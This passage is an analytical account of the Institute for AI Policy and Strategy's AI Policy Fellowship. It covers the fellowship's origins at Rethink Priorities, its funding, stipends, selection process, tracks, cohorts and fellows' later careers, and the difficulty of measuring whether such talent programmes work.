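In the months after Ben Cottier published his study of language models, RP's AIGS team moved away from research of that length, and by June 2023 it was concentrating on briefings and quick, short papers. Michael Aird explained that governments had become far more interested in AI than people had expected, which opened many chances to influence policy, and that events were overtaking long strategic studies. He wanted the team to think somewhat more about governments and less about AI companies, and to do more to promote particular proposals. The team had also narrowed its work to four subjects, with one to three people on each: computing power, China, safety practices at AI companies, and US regulation.

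RP relaunched the team as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) later that year. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes a think tank with three teams, working on AI regulation, computing power, and international governance and China. It no longer had a separate group on company practices. IAPS's two main tasks were research that led to concrete recommendations and "strengthening coordination and talent pipelines", so bringing new people into the field was part of its purpose from the start.

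Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 in January 2024 and added $828,049 in April. Both grants were for salaries and other operating costs, including "researcher development". The foundation did not say how much of the $3.7 million was for fellows. Stipends for the first cohort came to about $180,000, so even if the grants covered all of them, they made up only about 5 per cent of the total.

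IAPS has its own name, leadership and website, but it still gets its legal status from RP. According to IAPS's *Governance*, in April 2026 RP was its fiscal sponsor, RP's operations department handled its administration, and IAPS was accountable to RP's board of directors. IAPS described itself in the same way on the web page for O'Brien's *After Mythos* (2026), a set of policy proposals that the former RP fellow published in May. It does not appear to have announced any change since. RP also provides IAPS staff with benefits, according to Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025). IAPS designs its AI governance fellowship and chooses the fellows, but the fellowship is still legally part of RP.

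### How the AI Policy Fellowship grew

IAPS first advertised its AI Policy Fellowship in early 2024, with places for ten people. Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship* reproduces the full call for applications. Fellows worked remotely, apart from two weeks in Washington at the start, and received $15,000, which IAPS called equivalent to $60,000 a year. That was slightly below the rate RP had offered two years earlier.

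The fellowship's purpose had changed more than its pay. RP had let people find out whether research suited them, while IAPS wanted to give fellows "the skills and connections necessary to obtain a longer-term career in AI governance" and looked for applicants willing to consider such a career. Anyone could apply, but IAPS expected the best candidates to be early- and mid-career professionals with some work experience.

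In the end IAPS took 12 fellows. The next year it added a better-paid Senior Fellow grade, according to a copy of the 2025 call on NoticeBard. Rutgers advertised the same pay rates to its students for 2026. IAPS raised both rates for the round that starts in February 2027.

| Round | Dates | Fellows | Full-time stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 July to 11 October | 12 | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1 September to 21 November | 29 | $15,000; Senior Fellows $22,000 |
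| 2026 | 1 June to 21 August | 28 | $15,000; Senior Fellows $22,000 |
| Spring 2027 | 22 February to 14 May | up to 45 | $18,000; Senior Fellows $24,000 |

The first round lasted 14 weeks and the later ones 12. The basic stipend per week rose from about $1,070 in 2024 to $1,250 in 2025 and $1,500 for 2027. Fellows who work from the Washington or London office in 2027 will get another $3,000. If IAPS fills all 45 places, the basic stipends alone will cost between $810,000 and $1.08 million, depending on how many go to Senior Fellows. In 2025 Peter Wildeford, who co-founded RP and is now IAPS's chief strategy officer, used *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* to advertise for a second member of the team that runs the fellowship.

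The number of applicants has grown faster than the number of places. IAPS chose its 29 fellows from over 5,600 people (IAPS, 2025), or about one in 190, whereas RP took about one for every 60 applications in 2021. If the same number of people applied for 45 places, about one in 125 would still get in.

Other fellowships have the same problem. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Żurek warns that staff who receive thousands of applications have little time for each and may choose less well. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,600 applications would take one person about 23 working weeks. A rejection at that stage is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work.

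### From application to project

In 2024 IAPS selected fellows much as RP had done. Applicants spent up to two hours answering written questions, staff judged them mainly on answers with the names removed, and the selectors refused requests for private meetings. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* sets out a longer process. Those who passed the initial application did a written task and a short recorded interview, then a live interview in November, and IAPS expected to make final decisions by early December. The recorded interview rules out anonymous judging at that stage. IAPS says it looks above all for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. It does not require technical expertise or policy experience.

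IAPS then asks successful applicants which projects and mentors they prefer, and proposes a match. The mentor has the final say. Most fellows join work their mentor is already doing, and only a few in each cohort pursue their own idea. Fellows therefore have less independence than in RP's AIGS fellowship, which advertised the chance to lead projects, but they are probably more likely to work on something a policymaker or think tank has asked for.

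Many mentors work outside IAPS. The 2026 mentors included Mauricio Baker of RAND, a large research organisation, and Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, which works on AI policy in the United States and Europe. Baker studies how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Other mentors are IAPS staff, such as Onni Aarne, who was on the AIGS team in 2023. Using outside mentors lets IAPS take more fellows than its own researchers could supervise, a limit on supervision that Aird and Buck Shlegeris had worried about in 2021. A fellowship coordinator gives each fellow weekly coaching on careers, productivity and project management, so the mentor can concentrate on the subject.

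The fellowship begins with two weeks in Washington, where fellows meet their supervisors, attend policy briefings, learn about AI systems and plan their projects. They then have ten weeks to carry them out. Those who stay in the city get a desk, daily lunch and regular events. IAPS says that fellows call the relationships they form with each other in the office one of the most valuable parts of the programme. Working alongside other fellows would have helped Tom, who found RP's remote summer so hard. But IAPS can't sponsor visas, so only people who already have the right to work in the United States can choose to stay. London fellows get office space but fewer events.

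More than half of the previous cohort extended their three-month fellowships by between four and 12 weeks. IAPS does not explain why. Some projects may have been worth continuing, and some fellows may not yet have had a job to go to.

### The Applied track and the shortage of non-researchers

For 2027, IAPS has divided the fellowship into two tracks. On the Research track, a fellow chooses a question with a supervisor in the first weeks, leads the analysis, and aims to finish with something publishable. On the Applied track, a fellow does several pieces of practical work, which may change in response to events. Earlier fellows have run policy workshops, helped to assess grant applications and worked on policy memos. IAPS recommends this track to people from government, operations, grantmaking or similar work who want to apply their skills to AI policy, and to researchers who want to move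 out of research.

People who study the field's training programmes have complained that they cater too much to researchers. One critic on the EA Forum knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety. Only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. The critic argued that someone could narrowly miss out on a research fellowship and still be exceptionally good at government work or advocacy. Such people may decide the field has no place for them. Employers then fill non-research jobs with former researchers, who had a way to show their commitment.

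A reader with long hiring experience disagreed with part of this, and thought it easier to teach a technical person to manage people than to teach a manager enough about the technology to set good priorities. The reader also thought the field already put a lot of effort into training people for government and policy. Żurek did find roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance, and guessed that several hundred people complete one each year. But she had less confidence in this part of her review than in any other, because employers publish so little about whom they need. Some unpublished data suggested a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who understand both policy and the technology.

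The Applied track is a reasonable response to that shortage. Christopher Clay had classed IAPS as primarily research-focused in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which compiled data on former fellows from nine programmes, but some IAPS fellows did applied work from the beginning. In 2024, for example, Tereza Zoumpalova led a public consultation of civil society groups before an international AI summit in Paris. The new track lets people apply for such work without first having to present themselves as researchers. Its effect will depend on how many of the 45 places go to it, which IAPS has not said.

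IAPS presents the track as a quick way to convert "existing professional skills", which a student with a talent for organising may not have. The Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for people with general rather than research skills, may suit that student better. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the programme's first residents were running workshops, supporting university groups and serving as chiefs of staff at new organisations.

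### Who gets in

The ten Senior Fellows in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include people more senior than the word "fellow" usually suggests. Yvette Bourcicot had been a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army, leading teams that wrote personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Gabriela Ramos had led UNESCO's work on a global agreement on AI ethics that 194 countries adopted. The other Senior Fellows included a Marine Corps pilot, a British diplomat and a professor of public administration.

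The other 18 were less senior, and ten of them were still studying. Three appear to have been undergraduates, including Randy Chang, who was in his second year at the University of North Carolina. IAPS has been open about this range. In its call, reposted by On Think Tanks as *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*, IAPS said its fellows all had a solid understanding of their own subject, IAPS's policy priorities, or both.

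Undergraduates can therefore get in, but these ones already had relevant experience. Chang had done AI policy research for the Central African Republic, in a joint project with the US State Department, and worked at a policy lab in Hong Kong. Rocio Perales Valdes was studying the inner workings of AI models and had researched legislation on deepfakes. Maximus Rafla had built a system for testing how well AI models could carry out social engineering attacks, which trick people into giving away access or information.

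Someone who is new to policy but knows another subject well has better prospects. Gabriel Hauss was a software engineer, Alba Su was writing a doctorate on AI systems that can explain their results, and Matteo Bulloni had a doctorate in bioengineering. Their biographies list little or no work on government policy. The cohort seems to have few people, if any, like Lizka Vaintrob or Tom, whom RP accepted in 2021 straight from university with little research experience. A person at that stage would probably do better to build up some evidence of ability elsewhere first. They could still apply to IAPS, since an application takes only a few hours, but it would be unlikely to succeed.

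### What fellows did next

IAPS published the next steps of all 12 fellows in its first cohort, in more detail than RP gave for any of its own cohorts. Six had found new jobs. Rida Fayyaz joined Microsoft, Vinay Hiremath went to GovAI, and Zoumpalova, Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt joined The Future Society. Romeo Dean was to join AI Futures Project, a non-profit started by a former OpenAI researcher, after finishing a master's degree. Tao Burga took on several research roles at once. Four others mainly continued with existing work or studies, one of them with a further fellowship at RAND. Jamie Bernardi planned to look for a job in UK AI policy.

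The three fellows who joined The Future Society had all done their fellowship projects with it. This fits Aird's argument that a fellowship helps an employer decide whom to hire. It also suggests that the choice of mentor matters a lot, since half of the new jobs were at the organisation where the fellow had already worked.

The cohort's record is good, but several of its members were already well established in the field. Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI governance, and had been a fellow at GovAI. Ulysse Richard worked on military uses of AI at the United Nations and returned to that job afterwards.

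Sumaya Nur Adan is one of the former fellows IAPS features on its website. As a fellow, she wrote about the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. She later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. By the time IAPS reported on her cohort, she was also a senior adviser to the UK government on AI risk. She had previously worked on how countries could share the benefits of AI. The fellowship may have given her contacts and a publication, but she would very likely have stayed in AI governance without it.

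Dave Banerjee's path is closer to what a beginner might hope for. As a fellow, Banerjee wrote a report on how to ensure that nobody has tampered with an AI system or given it secret loyalties, then joined the IAPS staff as a researcher. IAPS has recruited at least some of its staff through its fellowship, whereas the staff of RP's AIGS team mostly came from outside.

IAPS also lists organisations where former fellows have taken full-time jobs: IAPS itself, RAND, The Future Society, AI Futures Project, the Institute for Progress, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Health Security. An employer can be listed even if it hired only one fellow. Five of the seven also appear among the next steps of the 2024 cohort, so the list adds less information about later fellows than its length suggests. IAPS does not appear to have published a similar account of what its 29 fellows from 2025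 did next, and the 2026 fellows finished too recently for one to be very informative.

### People who take several fellowships

Severin Field, a fellow in 2026, had a master's degree in computer science, had worked as an AI engineer at Intel and had recently completed MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. At IAPS, Field contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI and published a blog post on what AI researchers think about self-improving AI. If Field now takes a job in AI policy, both MATS and IAPS can count it as a success, so adding up the two programmes' results could count the same career twice.

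Dividing the credit is also difficult in principle. Suppose someone like Field had a 30 per cent chance of such a job with neither fellowship, 50 per cent with either one alone, and 60 per cent with both. The first programme would then add 20 percentage points and the second only ten, even though either would add 20 on its own. The first may also have helped the person get into the second, as MATS plausibly did for Field.

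At least four other members of the 2026 cohort had already held fellowships or similar research positions in AI safety or governance. For example, Calvin Duff had done GovAI's winter fellowship, and Kristina Kempkey had done research at MATS. In Clay's data, about a fifth of more than 600 former fellows had done at least one other programme. Of the 12 from IAPS, four had done another fellowship beforehand and none did one afterwards.

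These figures are probably too low. Clay found people through their LinkedIn profiles, which he thought covered between a third and a half of all former fellows. People are also less likely to list a minor programme on LinkedIn. He counted nine links between IAPS and GovAI, which seems inconsistent with only four IAPS fellows having done anything else. Christian Chung, from the 2024 cohort, went from IAPS to the fellowship at RAND.

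Taking two programmes isn't necessarily wasteful, because if a fellowship mainly provides a salary and a mentor during a career change, some people will need three months of that and others six. But thousands of people apply for a few dozen places, so giving someone a second fellowship leaves one fewer place for newcomers.

Nobody seems to be collecting better evidence. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes, not including IAPS, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters also asked whether employers could have hired someone equally good without the fellowship. If The Future Society, for example, could have done so, the fellowship changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field. IAPS, like RP, could compare its fellows with the applicants it nearly accepted. It would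 have to record which other fellowships those applicants took, because some will have gone to GovAI or MATS, and comparing fellows with them would show only how much better IAPS is than those programmes.
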